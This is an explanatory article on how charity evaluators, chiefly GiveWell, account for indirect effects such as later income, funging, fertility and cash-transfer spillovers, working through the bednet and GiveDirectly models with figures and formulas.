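# Indirect effects in evaluating charities and AI safety grants

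## What are indirect effects, and when do they change which charity is best?

An indirect effect, or flow-through effect, is any consequence of a charitable programme other than the one it aims for. A charity that hands out bednets aims to prevent deaths from malaria, but the people who survive go on to work, eat, have families and use public services. Some of these effects are good and some may be bad. Charity evaluators, organisations that compare programmes by the good they do per dollar, disagree about which of them to count. Funders of AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, may face a harder version of this problem, because the indirect effects of their grants could be larger than the direct effects and could work against them.

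### One bednet and its consequences

Suppose a family in Uganda receives an insecticide-treated net from a mass campaign. The figures below come from *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), a report by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that directs large sums to such campaigns. The net costs about $4.25 to deliver, excluding government staff time. There is a 63% chance that someone uses it, and a net in use covers an average of 1.8 people for about two years. Roughly one in six of those people is under five. Among children that age without nets, malaria and the illnesses it worsens kill about 0.64% a year, and sleeping under a net halves that risk. By these figures, distributing about 800 nets prevents one young child's death.

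Malaria causes illness far more often than death, and by the same figures, every three nets prevent about one case in someone under 15. GiveWell estimates that each case prevented raises the person's adult income by 0.6%. This is after cutting the estimate from two studies of twentieth-century eradication campaigns by almost three-quarters because the evidence is weak. Schooling may be part of the link. In *Associations between the use of insecticide-treated nets in early childhood*, Mrema, Okumu and colleagues (2023) traced about 5,200 young adults in rural Tanzania whose net use fieldworkers had recorded when they were small. Those who had slept under a treated net at half or more of the early visits had 47% higher odds of finishing secondary school, after adjustment for wealth, caregivers' education and year of birth. They were also a little less likely to have had children by about age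 20, though the data are nearly as consistent with no difference. Families that kept children under nets may have differed in other ways too, so some of the schooling gap may be unrelated to malaria.

Insecticide-treated bed nets also protect people who don't use them. In *Quantifying the direct and indirect protection provided by insecticide treated bed nets*, Unwin, Sherrard-Smith and colleagues (2023) simulated a population in which 60% of people carried the malaria parasite and half then began to use treated nets. Prevalence fell to 33% among users and about 47% among non-users, because the insecticide kills mosquitoes and fewer infected people can pass the parasite on.

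Later effects are harder to trace. If the net saves a child, the parents may have fewer children than they otherwise would have. GiveWell, relying on a 2014 review by its adviser David Roodman, thinks that where fertility is high, each death averted prevents less than half a birth, which would leave the population larger. A larger or richer population eats more, including more meat, and *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the added suffering of farmed animals could exceed the benefit to people. The health ministry has fewer patients to treat, but its staff spend time on the campaign, which GiveWell values at about $47,000 for each $1 million of outside money. The surviving child may also have children and grandchildren.

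### The basic terms

A programme's direct effect is the change in the outcome it aims at, which for the net is deaths averted. The later income, the smaller families, the meat and the ministry's budget are all indirect effects. A spillover is an indirect effect on people the programme did not treat, such as the neighbours without nets in the simulation.

All of these are measured against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. A wrong counterfactual can distort an estimate as badly as a forgotten effect. In 2023 GiveWell assumed that 5 to 10% of people would have got a net elsewhere without a campaign. It later raised this to 25 to 30% for young children based on survey data, which lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 20 to 25%, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a December 2025 review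 of weaknesses its staff had found in their own work.

A cost-effectiveness model calculates the good a programme does per dollar from separate estimates. The arithmetic that led to one death per 800 nets is a small part of such a model. Modellers have to decide which effects to include, and they choose differently. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which funds many of GiveWell's recommendations, leaves out second-order benefits such as the income gains from health programmes, while GiveWell includes them. The two organisations still reach similar totals for GiveWell's grants, despite counting different benefits. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that its own estimates for a sample of those grants average 1.11 times GiveWell's, because GiveWell discounts weak evidence more heavily, which largely offsets the extra benefits it counts.

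### Putting deaths, income and happiness on one scale

To add a death averted to a rise in income, an evaluator has to decide how much each is worth. GiveWell does this in units of value, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. The number of units it assigns to any other outcome is that outcome's moral weight. The current weights in GiveWell (2025) are 134 for averting the death of a five-year-old, 84 for a newborn, 12 for someone over 80, and 2.3 for preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability.

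These weights are judgements, and they have changed considerably. In early 2019 they reflected the personal values of GiveWell's staff, who put a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. The research firm IDinsight then surveyed about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents cared more than the staff about preventing deaths, especially those of young children. GiveWell raised both figures to 100, then varied them by age, using a survey of about 70 donors to help. Some of the IDinsight respondents' answers can't be converted into a number. GiveWell's *IDinsight*, a page on a follow-up grant, reports that about 38% of respondents always preferred to avert child deaths, even when the interviewers offered up to $10 million in extra consumption instead. GiveWell describes its current approach as unsatisfactory.

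Some evaluators measure happiness instead. A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. If ten people each feel half a point better for two years, they gain ten WELLBYs in total. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* applies this measure to two of GiveWell's main inputs, doubled consumption and a child's death averted. WELLBYs are useful for assessing indirect effects because they put a mother's relief and a neighbour's envy on the same scale as the recipient's own gain. Deaths are harder to value this way, because evaluators must decide which score on the scale is no better than not being alive.

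### When the ranking changes

Let D be the value of a programme's direct effect for a given sum of money, and let f be its flow-through ratio, the value of its indirect effects divided by the value of its direct effects. (Nick Beckstead proposed the ratio in a 2013 comment on GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*.) Then

total value = D + fD = D(1 + f).

Later income from nets in Uganda gives an idea of the size of f. Per $1 million, GiveWell values averted deaths at 39,269 units and later income at 18,551, so income alone contributes about 0.47 to f. The ratio depends on moral weights as well as facts, so a donor who valued income twice as highly relative to lives would get 0.94 from the same evidence.

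GiveWell's 2025 blog post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives very rough figures for what $10,000 can do in three programmes: double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a deformity that makes walking painful) in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Averting a lifetime of clubfoot has a moral weight of 30, and averting the death of a child aged one to four has a weight of 127. The direct effects are therefore 15, 240 and 254 units. The flow-through ratios in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

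| Programme | Direct effect | Same f for all | Different f | f below −1 for malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 15 | 22.5 (f = 0.5) | 30 (f = 1) | 30 (f = 1) |
| Clubfoot treatment | 240 | 360 (f = 0.5) | 360 (f = 0.5) | 360 (f = 0.5) |
| Malaria prevention | 254 | 381 (f = 0.5) | 330 (f = 0.3) | −51 (f = −1.2) |

With the same f for all three charities, every total grows by half and malaria prevention stays on top, so a donor choosing among them could have ignored indirect effects. If the ratios differ, clubfoot treatment can overtake malaria prevention. If f for malaria prevention is below −1, its indirect effects are bad and larger than its direct benefit, so the programme does harm overall and even the cash transfers are better.

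A shared f leaves the ranking unchanged only while f is above −1. At −1 every programme is worth nothing, and below −1 the ranking reverses, because the programme with the largest direct effect does the most harm. So a donor who suspects that saving lives and raising incomes are both harmful on balance can't rely on the original ranking, even if the harm is proportional to the direct effect.

How much f has to differ depends on how close the direct effects are. Programme B, which has the smaller direct effect, overtakes programme A when (1 + f of B) divided by (1 + f of A) exceeds D of A divided by D of B, provided that A's f is above −1. If malaria prevention had no indirect effects, clubfoot treatment would need an f of only 0.06 to match it, while cash transfers would need an f of about 16. Modest indirect effects can therefore change the ranking when direct effects are close, but only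 very large ones can close a gap like the one between cash and malaria prevention. The size of that gap depends partly on the moral weights. At the 48 units that GiveWell's staff gave a child's death in early 2019, two deaths averted would come to 96 units, and cash would need an f of about 5.4.

### Three reasons for leaving an effect out

Every model omits some effects. Evaluators may leave out an effect because it is too small to matter, because it is about the same for all the options, or because nobody knows how to estimate it. They often mention these reasons together, but the reasons have very different consequences for the ranking.

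Leaving out an indirect effect is easiest to defend when the effect is small. Bed nets can catch fire, and some people report itchy skin. GiveWell leaves both out, reasoning that governments and the press would have noticed a large number of burns from the 2.5 billion nets that campaigns handed out between 2004 and 2021.

An indirect effect can also be ignored when it adds about the same percentage to every option being compared. Preventing illness saves families and clinics the cost of treatment, and when GiveWell estimated this saving separately for its top child-health charities, it was always around 20%. GiveWell now adds 20% to each. This doesn't affect the choice among those charities, but it matters when comparing one of them with cash transfers, because there is no reason to expect cash to save the same share in treatment costs.

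Leaving out an effect because its size is unknown amounts to entering it as zero, and zero needs as much support as any other number. If the direction of the effect is clear, a rough guess is better. For example, GiveWell adds 25% to its estimate for New Incentives, a programme that pays caregivers in Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated, because vaccination also protects unvaccinated people. It does this without modelling how the diseases spread. If the direction is unclear, the estimate should be a range. In the example, if f for malaria prevention could be anywhere between −1.2 and 2, the total for malaria prevention is between −51 and 762 units, so it could do more or less good than clubfoot treatment, which totals 360.

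Other health programmes that prevent some of the same deaths may lower the value of nets by as much as 20% in places like Nigeria. GiveWell gives two reasons for not modelling these indirect overlaps: they are very uncertain, and they would barely change the ranking of health programmes. It adds that they could matter more for comparisons with programmes that raise incomes. The small effect on the ranking is a good reason to leave them out, but uncertainty alone would not have been enough.

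### Greaves's doubt

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that effects nobody can estimate cancel out in expectation for trivial acts, but not for bednets. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past her is just as likely to do so, and the expected difference is zero. Saving children, however, has systematic effects on population size, which may be much larger than the benefit to the children themselves. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad, but they are arguments of different kinds and do not cancel out in the same way. The same is true of the worry, which Greaves takes from Emily Clough, that health services paid for by outsiders make governments less inclined to provide their own. Being unable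 to weigh such reasons against each other does not justify treating them as equally strong. We therefore have no grounds for setting f at zero, or at any other particular value, and we cannot rule out that it is below −1. If that is right, we may be unable to say even in expectation whether buying a net does more good than harm, and then we have no firm basis for ranking charities by their consequences.

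## How do charity evaluators put indirect effects into their models?

Evaluators have to rank charities even if Greaves is right that some effects can't be estimated. GiveWell calculates a few indirect effects in its model of insecticide-treated nets, adds a guessed percentage for others and leaves out the rest.

### GiveWell's model of nets, step by step

The figures in this walk-through are for Uganda and come from the December 2023 version of the model. GiveWell expresses a programme's value as a multiple of the value of giving the same money as cash to very poor households. In this version, giving $1 million in cash produces about 3,350 units of value.

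Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets for national campaigns, spends $1 million. It costs $22.15 to get one more child under five sleeping under a net, so the money reaches about 45,000 children, and each net protects for about two years. The death rate without nets is the 0.64% a year given earlier, and nets cut it by 51%:

45,000 × 2 × 0.64% × 51% ≈ 294 deaths averted.

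That is about $3,400 per death averted. The moral weight in this version was 116 units for averting the death of a child under five, so averting these deaths is worth about 34,100 units, or 10 times the value of giving the same amount as cash transfers.

Even this first step involves a large guess. A child weakened by malaria may die of malnutrition or another infection, and GiveWell assumes 0.75 such deaths for every death that official estimates attribute to malaria. Averting these deaths is part of the direct effect, and without it the result would be about 6 times cash instead of 10. The 0.75 is a compromise between trial results that implied up to 1.5, malaria experts who suggested 0.5 to 1, and GiveWell's own work on water chlorination, where the equivalent figure was 2.7.

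GiveWell's model also includes the protection that nets give to neighbours, though not as a separate entry. In the trials, offering people nets cut malaria cases by 45%, and about 70% of those offered a net used it. GiveWell divides 45% by 70% to get a 64% reduction for each user, then lowers this to 51% to account for insecticide resistance and doubts about the evidence. Some of the 45% was probably protection for people who did not use their nets, which GiveWell's method counts as protection for users. The total will still be roughly right if net use is about as common now as it was in the trials, which GiveWell thinks it is.

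Nets also avert about 70 deaths among older children and adults, at 73 units each. Later income is the next entry. The nets prevent about 80,000 cases of malaria in people under 15, and the 0.6% rise in adult income for each case is about 0.0086 of a doubling. GiveWell assumes that the gain starts after ten years and lasts for 40, and it discounts future gains by 4% a year, which makes the whole stream worth 13.4 years of gain today. It then multiplies by two, because people share their income with their families:

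0.0086 × 13.4 × 2 ≈ 0.23 units per case.

This is tiny compared with averting a death, but there are so many cases that they add 18,551 units. Of the benefits so far, 59% come from averting deaths of children under five, 9% from averting deaths at older ages and 32% from higher income. GiveWell admits it is nervous that such a speculative effect makes up so much of the total.

In the remaining steps, GiveWell adds 38% for benefits and downsides it has not modelled, takes off 4% because the foundation's surveys may overstate how many people its nets protect, and takes off 32% for funging, the displacement of other funders' money.

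| Running total for $1 million in Uganda | Units of value | Multiple of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted under five | 34,100 | 10.2 |
| With older deaths | 39,300 | 11.7 |
| With later income | 57,800 | 17.3 |
| After adding 38% for unmodelled effects | 79,700 | 23.8 |
| After subtracting 4% for monitoring | 76,500 | 22.8 |
| After subtracting 32% for funging | 52,000 | 15.5 |

### When another funder would have paid

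If GiveWell's money pays for nets that someone else would have bought, its real effect is whatever the other funder buys instead. Let p be the chance that another funder would have stepped in, V the value of the nets and v the value of what that funder does with the money it saves. The expected loss, as a share of V, is

p × (1 − v/V).

For Uganda, GiveWell put p at 40%. The likely replacements were the Global Fund, which funds work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the President's Malaria Initiative, a US government programme. GiveWell guessed that their alternative projects would do about a fifth as much good per dollar as nets, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. This raises the cost of preventing a young child's death from about $3,400 to about $5,000.

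GiveWell's staff thought the funging adjustment, which depends on their judgement of what two other funders would have done, could reasonably be anywhere from −14% to −58%. That range moves the final result between 20 and 10 times cash. Their range for the 38% adjustment for unmodelled effects moves it only between 14 and 17 times cash. The result is therefore more sensitive to the funging adjustment than to all the unmodelled effects together.

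The evidence for that judgement is thin, because nobody can observe what the other funders would have done. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a page on a $96 million grant made in December 2024, says staff looked at past funding trends and interviewed officials. They estimated a 15% chance of funging in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 20% in Nigeria and 25% in Chad and Zambia, though for Zambia they thought anything from 0 to 50% was plausible. The Global Fund considers what other donors are likely to give when it divides its money among countries, so a grant made now could reduce its contribution in the next funding round. GiveWell did not include this possible reduction in the estimate.

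The problem grows with the size of the grant. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell is providing roughly two thirds of the funding for these campaigns, according to its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), which lists the reaction of other funders as a main uncertainty. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell estimates that only about 46 million more nets will reach people because of it. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets itself. It is now expected to spend that money on delivering the nets GiveWell pays for.

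In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), a review in which staff looked for weaknesses in their own research, GiveWell acknowledged that it had studied funging too little. It then paid $197,000 for an outside review of the question, but postponed most of its other work on funging to deal with the American aid cuts of 2025.

### The model since 2023

Estimates for later grants use the same steps with different numbers. The table compares the Uganda figures with two later estimates for Nigeria. One is for a campaign in Ondo state, described in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025), and the other is for the Nigerian part of the December 2024 grant.

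| | Uganda, December 2023 | Ondo, August 2024 | Four Nigerian states, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths under five alone | 10 times cash | 6 times | 6 times |
| Share of benefits: under five, older, income | 59%, 9%, 32% | 41%, 32%, 27% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| Unmodelled effects | +38% | +38% | +53% |
| Grantee adjustment | −4% | −4% | −4% |
| Funging | −32% | −11% | −15% |
| Result | 15.5 times cash | 16 times | 15 times |

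The final results are almost the same, but the two Nigerian estimates depend much more on benefits other than young children's lives. When GiveWell made the December 2024 grant, it required nets from the Against Malaria Foundation to reach at least 8 times cash. The estimate for the Nigerian states is about 7 times cash if it includes only deaths averted, at all ages, and the deductions for monitoring and funging. On the same basis, the estimate for Ondo is about 8, below the bar of 10 for that kind of grant. Both met their bars because GiveWell also counted later income and the unmodelled effects.

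By May 2026 the bar had fallen to 6, and GiveWell estimated the Congolese grant at 16 times "our benchmark", the phrase its newer pages use instead of "cash transfers". The 25th and 75th percentiles of that estimate were 5.4 and 20.8.

### Scoring the effects that nobody has modelled

The 38% is a sum of separate guesses. For each effect, GiveWell's staff guess how much the programme's estimated value would change if they modelled the effect properly. They then score the effect from 0 to 3 on justification, ease of modelling and consistency. Justification scores 3 if there is strong direct evidence, such as a trial in a similar setting, and 1 if the size of the effect is little more than a guess. Ease of modelling scores 3 if the method is clear and simple, and 0 if no reasonable model is possible. Consistency scores 3 if GiveWell's other models include the effect, and 1 if the effect matters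 just as much for other programmes but their models leave it out.

Each point is worth 10% of the original guess. Illness from malaria, for example, has a rough guess of 15% and scores 3, 2 and 1, a total of six points, so it enters the model at 15% × 60%, or 9%. No effect can score more than nine points, so every guess shrinks by at least 10%.

*GiveWell's approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors* (Joshi, 2022) reproduces the full table for all of GiveWell's top programmes. The entries for nets are below, next to those in the December 2023 model.

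| Effect or correction | Rough guess, 2022 | Weight | Entered in 2022 | Entered in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness from malaria | 15% | 60% | 9% | 9% |
| Short-term anaemia | 15% | 60% | 9% | 9% |
| Stillbirths | 10% | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Treatment costs saved | 10% | 60% | 6% | 20% |
| Other diseases spread by mosquitoes | 5% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Investment of extra income | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
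| Less immunity to malaria later | −10% | 40% | −4% | −4% |
| Insecticide resistance in the original trials | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Nets going to areas with more malaria | 3% | 80% | 2.4% | 2% |
| Different mosquito species | −5% | 40% | −2% | −2% |
| Extra money reaching lower-priority areas | varies | 50% | none given | −15% in Uganda |
| Effect on fertility | ? | 30% | none given | left out |

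The last column adds up to 38%. The biggest change was in treatment costs, where GiveWell replaced 6% with its flat 20%. This one revision raised the Uganda result from about 14 times cash to 15.5.

Some entries, such as the one for mosquito species, only correct the estimate of how well nets work. The others are separate effects, and together they increase the modelled benefits by nearly half. With later income included, the flow-through ratio for nets is about 1.2, or 0.9 if stillbirths count as part of the direct effect. By GiveWell's figures, the indirect effects of nets are therefore worth about as much as averting the deaths that nets prevent.

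The scoring is quick and transparent, but it mixes different reasons for giving an effect less weight. A low score for justification is a reason to doubt the guess. A low score for consistency can also be a fair reason to give an effect less weight, because counting it for one charity and ignoring it for others would bias the comparison. Ease of modelling, however, has nothing to do with how large an effect is. One of the largest guesses in the 2022 table was 40%, for deworming's non-income benefits in later life. It scored zero for both justification and ease of modelling and one for consistency, so it entered the model at 4%.

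GiveWell replaced the scoring table in July 2024. The Ondo estimate a month later still had an adjustment of 38%, but by December the adjustment for the Nigerian states was 53%. The 2023 list also adds up to 53% without the 15% deduction for money reaching lower-priority areas. GiveWell had probably moved that correction elsewhere, because in the December grant it adjusted its estimates of malaria deaths directly for the areas it expected the nets to reach.

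### The missing number for births

The 2022 table had a row called "Effect on fertility" for nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A supplements. Staff had scored the effect at one point on each criterion, which gave it a weight of 30%, but each row had a question mark instead of a rough guess to multiply by that weight. The table had no such row for New Incentives, whose payments for vaccination also save children's lives.

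In the December 2023 report, GiveWell lists births among the factors it has excluded, mainly because people disagree on the ethical question of whether a birth that does not happen makes saving a life less valuable. It also says that those who helped set the moral weights may already have taken births into account. If some did and others did not, the weight of 116 includes an unknown allowance for fertility, and a later modeller who added an explicit one could count the effect twice.

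In practice, the effect is counted as zero. This may do little harm when GiveWell compares nets with malaria medicine, since both save young children in similar places. It is harder to defend when GiveWell compares either one with deworming or cash, where far more of the benefit comes from income.

### Shrinking a harm towards zero

Joshi works for SoGive, a British group that analyses charities, and submitted the critique to a GiveWell contest for people who could change its mind. The scoring is a form of shrinkage, which moves an uncertain estimate towards a prior belief, in this case always zero. This is cautious for benefits, because a charity gets less credit when the evidence is poor. But it also means that a charity looks better when less is known about the harm it does.

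The table had more than 60 adjustments, and 18 of them were negative. The largest was for deworming that happens anyway, when families buy pills themselves or another charity hands them out. GiveWell guessed that this lowers the value of a deworming programme by 35%. The guess scored four points, so it entered the model at −14%. Joshi points out that a prior of zero is unrealistic here, because it assumes that nobody would take a deworming pill without the programme.

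Joshi then estimated the same effect from data. A report from Kenya suggested that 20% of people get treatment elsewhere in any six months, or 36% in a year. The trial behind GiveWell's estimate already included about 5%, which leaves 31%. About half of the worms return within six months, so Joshi counted half of the overlap. Some of the pills are also poor. Joshi assumed that 90% are generic, that 46% of generics pass quality tests and that the rest work half as well, which makes the average pill about 76% effective:

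31% × 50% × 76% ≈ 11.7%.

This is close to GiveWell's 14%, and using it would make the deworming charities look only 1 to 2% better. Joshi calls the match a coincidence, and the two methods have nothing in common. The example supports the criticism of the method, but it does not show that GiveWell's number made the charities look too good; if anything, it made them look slightly worse than they should.

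The general objection still holds. A better rule would shrink each guess towards a realistic prior:

entry = w × guess + (1 − w) × prior,

where w is the weight from the scores. With GiveWell's guess of −35%, a weight of 40% and a prior of, say, −20%, the entry would be −26%. That doesn't mean every harm should count in full. If evaluators shrink benefits and leave harms alone, they will underrate the charities whose downsides they have studied most closely.

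For nets, entering the loss of immunity and the difference in mosquito species at their full −10% and −5% would make little difference, lowering the Uganda result from 15.5 to about 14.6 times cash. For New Incentives, Joshi found that using the unshrunk guesses for harms would lower cost-effectiveness by about 8%. This crude check covered only the harms that GiveWell had put a number on, so it left out fertility, which GiveWell had marked with a question mark.

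GiveWell thanked Joshi for the entry. A year later, it gave its fullest defence of shrinkage in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which addresses a different problem, the optimizer's curse. An evaluator who picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high by luck. Noah Haber, one of the contest's winners, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell preferred to keep lowering doubtful inputs one at a time, as it does when it cuts the measured effect of deworming on income by 87%. It argued that Haber's rule would penalise the same uncertainty twice. It also conceded that it cannot tell whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it almost never sees the true values. GiveWell's argument for lowering inputs applies to benefits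 that look too good, and gives no reason to lower the estimate of a poorly measured harm.

### What different evaluators leave out

Other evaluators count different effects. Coefficient Giving leaves out later income but discounts evidence less heavily than GiveWell does. In 2022 it found that its method rated the same grants 18% more cost-effective than GiveWell's did, and it began using this figure to convert between the two. For its riskier grants, such as those that try to change government policy, it has to assume how often they succeed and how long the results last. It thinks GiveWell might be more sceptical of those assumptions.

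A single conversion factor works only if the missing benefits are about the same share of every programme's total. This is now closer to being true of GiveWell's top charities. Later income used to make up between 10 and 40% of their benefits, partly because staff had built the models separately. GiveWell has since made the assumptions more consistent, and the range is now 20 to 30%. Leaving out income could change the ratio between two charities by a factor of up to 1.5 under the old figures, but only up to about 1.14 under the new ones. Cash transfers are different because they are meant to increase income. Leaving out later income cuts the modelled benefits of nets in Uganda by a third but doesn't reduce the immediate gains from cash.

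GiveWell lists many effects of nets that it excludes, and gives a reason for each. Besides births, fires and itching, it leaves out gains in adults' productivity while they are free of malaria, because one trial found only weak evidence of them and another appears to have found none. It also leaves out the use of nets for fishing, damage to the private market for nets, quarrels over who gets them, and the contribution of mass campaigns to future insecticide resistance. The list does not include effects on farmed animals or on the long-run course of society.

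A model that covers more causes would not necessarily include indirect effects. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a cross-cause model that puts global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe on a common scale. A donor can use it to compare bed nets with a campaign for better treatment of hens. But to count the extra chickens eaten by people the nets save, a modeller would still have to estimate that effect separately and include it in the value of the nets.

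## Do cash transfers help or harm the neighbours?

The charity GiveDirectly sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to poor households in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda, with no conditions on how they use it. GiveWell assumed that the recipients' neighbours lost slightly from these transfers, until a large experiment in Kenya found that they spent about as much extra as the recipients did. Most of the other percentages that GiveWell adds to its models are guesses that nobody has been able to check.

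Cash transfers can help or harm neighbours. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* gives the example of a farmer who uses the money to have more grain milled. If the mill often stands idle, its owner grinds the extra grain at the usual price and has more to spend, which passes the money on to other people. If the mill is at full capacity, she may raise her price, and households that received nothing then pay more for flour. Even if prices stay the same, envy can demoralise neighbours, who may then earn less. Some neighbours may also keep up their spending by selling livestock or a bicycle to recipients, which leaves them with less income later.

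### The guess

GiveWell left effects on neighbours out of its model until 2018, when it reviewed five studies of GiveDirectly's transfers. Three followed the same trial in western Kenya. People who received no cash in villages where others did consumed 4% less than people in untreated villages after nine months, a difference that could be due to chance, and 16% less after three years. A separate analysis estimated a loss of 14%. A trial in Rwanda implied a loss of 12%. The fifth study, a private draft from a much larger experiment in Kenya, found a gain of 7% within treated villages and almost no effect across villages.

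GiveWell (2018) tried to combine these results in a model but did not trust it, because the model lacked two important numbers: how many neighbours each recipient has and how quickly the effect fades with distance. A small loss to each neighbour could outweigh the recipient's gain if there were enough neighbours. GiveWell judged the net effect to be minimal, but took 5% off its estimate for cash because three studies had found harm, and rising prices were a plausible cause of it.

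Berk Özler, the World Bank economist who had worked out the 12% figure for Rwanda, asked on Twitter why GiveWell had published before its main source was public, why it gave little weight to trials in Mexico, the Philippines and Malawi, and why it looked only at consumption. GiveWell replied that ignoring private results would make its recommendations less accurate, and that early results had generally matched the final ones. It said it was estimating the effects of GiveDirectly's programme, not of cash transfers in general, and admitted it had not made this clear. It had left out happiness because richer neighbours are probably happier, so adding the effects on consumption and happiness together could count the same benefit twice.

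The first reply turned out to be weak in this case. The draft showed only small gains across villages, but the published paper showed large ones. GiveWell thinks the results differed mainly because the draft sorted areas into broad categories, while the paper measured how much cash had arrived near each household. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2019) had already reported the large gains in a public working paper, but GiveWell kept the 5% deduction in its model until 2024. In 2021 GiveWell explained that it had not reviewed the full results because its other grants were at least five times as cost-effective as cash, so no likely revision would change where it sent money.

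### The experiment

The final results are in Egger, Haushofer and colleagues' *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). The researchers divided 653 villages in Siaya County into 68 groups and randomly assigned 33 to be high-intensity and 35 to be low-intensity. They then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in each high-intensity group, and one third in each low-intensity group, to receive cash. In those villages GiveDirectly paid $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, about one household in three. The payment was three quarters of what such a household spends in a year. In the 12 months with the most payments, the transfers equalled about 16% of the treated areas' annual output.

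If cash also helps an untreated village a kilometre away, a simpler trial that compares the two villages understates the gain. The two-stage draw in Siaya addressed this by randomising how much money arrived around each village, so the researchers could compare non-recipients who had a lot of cash arriving within 2 km with those who had little.

Interviewers visited households a median of 19 months after payments were due to begin. Recipients were spending $339 a year more than they would have without the programme, and non-recipients $335 more, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Both increases were about 13%. Non-recipients had not run down their savings or borrowed more. Most of their extra income came from wages, and businesses in untreated villages took in 48% more revenue. The researchers also checked the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month. Prices rose by 0.1% on average,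 and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving.

To see how a transfer can grow as it changes hands, let m be the share of each extra dollar that people spend on local output. If everyone who earns the money does the same, a dollar adds

m + m² + m³ + … = m/(1 − m)

dollars to the local economy. The researchers put m at 0.76, which gives about 3.2. They then measured this multiplier directly, getting 2.58 by adding up spending and investment and 2.47 by adding up incomes. Each dollar transferred therefore raised local output by about $2.50. Their tentative explanation for the stable prices is that local businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop has one worker, and the average business outside farming sees 1.9 customers an hour.

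The multiplier estimate is imprecise, with standard errors of 1.44 and 1.71 for the two measures. If recipients spent the money locally and their neighbours gained nothing, one would expect a multiplier of roughly 1, and the data are only weak evidence against that value (p = 0.07 when the two measures are tested together). One of the five authors, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly. GiveWell paid for an independent reanalysis, which found no major problems.

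### GiveWell's new estimate

The re-evaluation appears in GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024). In Rwanda, $1 million reaches about 3,323 people who each consume $533 worth of goods a year. In the first year their consumption rises by 76%, which is worth 0.82 of a doubling. Smaller gains over the next nine years add another 134% of that, and GiveWell takes off 10% because richer recipients probably gain more:

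3,323 × 0.82 × 2.34 × 0.90 ≈ 5,740 units.

For the neighbours, GiveWell starts with the multiplier of 2.5. It keeps 70% of this, because the rest is the recipients' own gain. Taken at face value, the Kenyan result would make spillovers worth about 180% of the recipients' benefits. GiveWell then keeps 60% for doubts about the study, 75% for differences between Siaya and Rwanda, and 80% because better-off neighbours gain most:

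2.5 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63.

Across the five countries, the result is between 59% and 68%.

| Benefit of $1 million in Rwanda | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Recipients' consumption | 5,736 |
| Non-recipients' consumption | 3,630 |
| Lower mortality | 837 |
| Other effects | 818 |
| Total | 11,021 |

The old estimate was 3,355 units, so cash in Rwanda now looks 3.3 times as good as before. Spillovers account for nearly two fifths of the increase. Most of the rest comes from recognising that Rwandan recipients are poorer than Kenyan ones and from assuming that their gains fade more slowly. The last row of benefits includes better health and a 2% deduction for envy. GiveWell keeps that deduction small because GiveDirectly now pays every household in a village. However, people 10 km away may hear about the money without getting any of the extra trade.

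The mortality figure comes from the same Kenyan experiment. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births and found that the transfers cut deaths before age five by 45%. GiveWell halved this estimate because it had no clear explanation and was much larger than the effect found in a review of government cash programmes. In a revised version, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2026) report that women did about half as much work in the three months before and after a birth, and that children ate better, which makes the result more plausible. However, death rates largely returned to their earlier level once the transfers ended. Cash is also still an expensive way to save lives. By GiveWell's figures, averting one young child's death costs about $208,000 with cash in Rwanda (4.8 deaths averted per $1 million), compared with about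 $5,000 with nets in Uganda.

### Are the discounts reasonable?

The 60% weight on the study influences the result most, yet its justification is the least precise. In a standard statistical model, a study with standard error e should get a weight of s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of one's beliefs before seeing it. The standard error here is about 1.4, so a 60% weight fits someone who thought beforehand that their guess about the multiplier could easily be off by 1.7. Someone who thought it could easily be off by only 0.7 would give the study a weight of 20%. Imprecision alone could therefore justify a much larger discount. But the multiplier is noisy partly because it sums many separate estimates. The rise in non-recipients' spending, $335 with a standard error of $123, is much stronger evidence that neighbours gained something.

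GiveWell shrinks the result towards a prior of zero. Choosing zero makes little difference here, because in Rwanda a prior of −5%, GiveWell's old assumption, would give a spillover of 62%, and a prior of +30% would give 70%.

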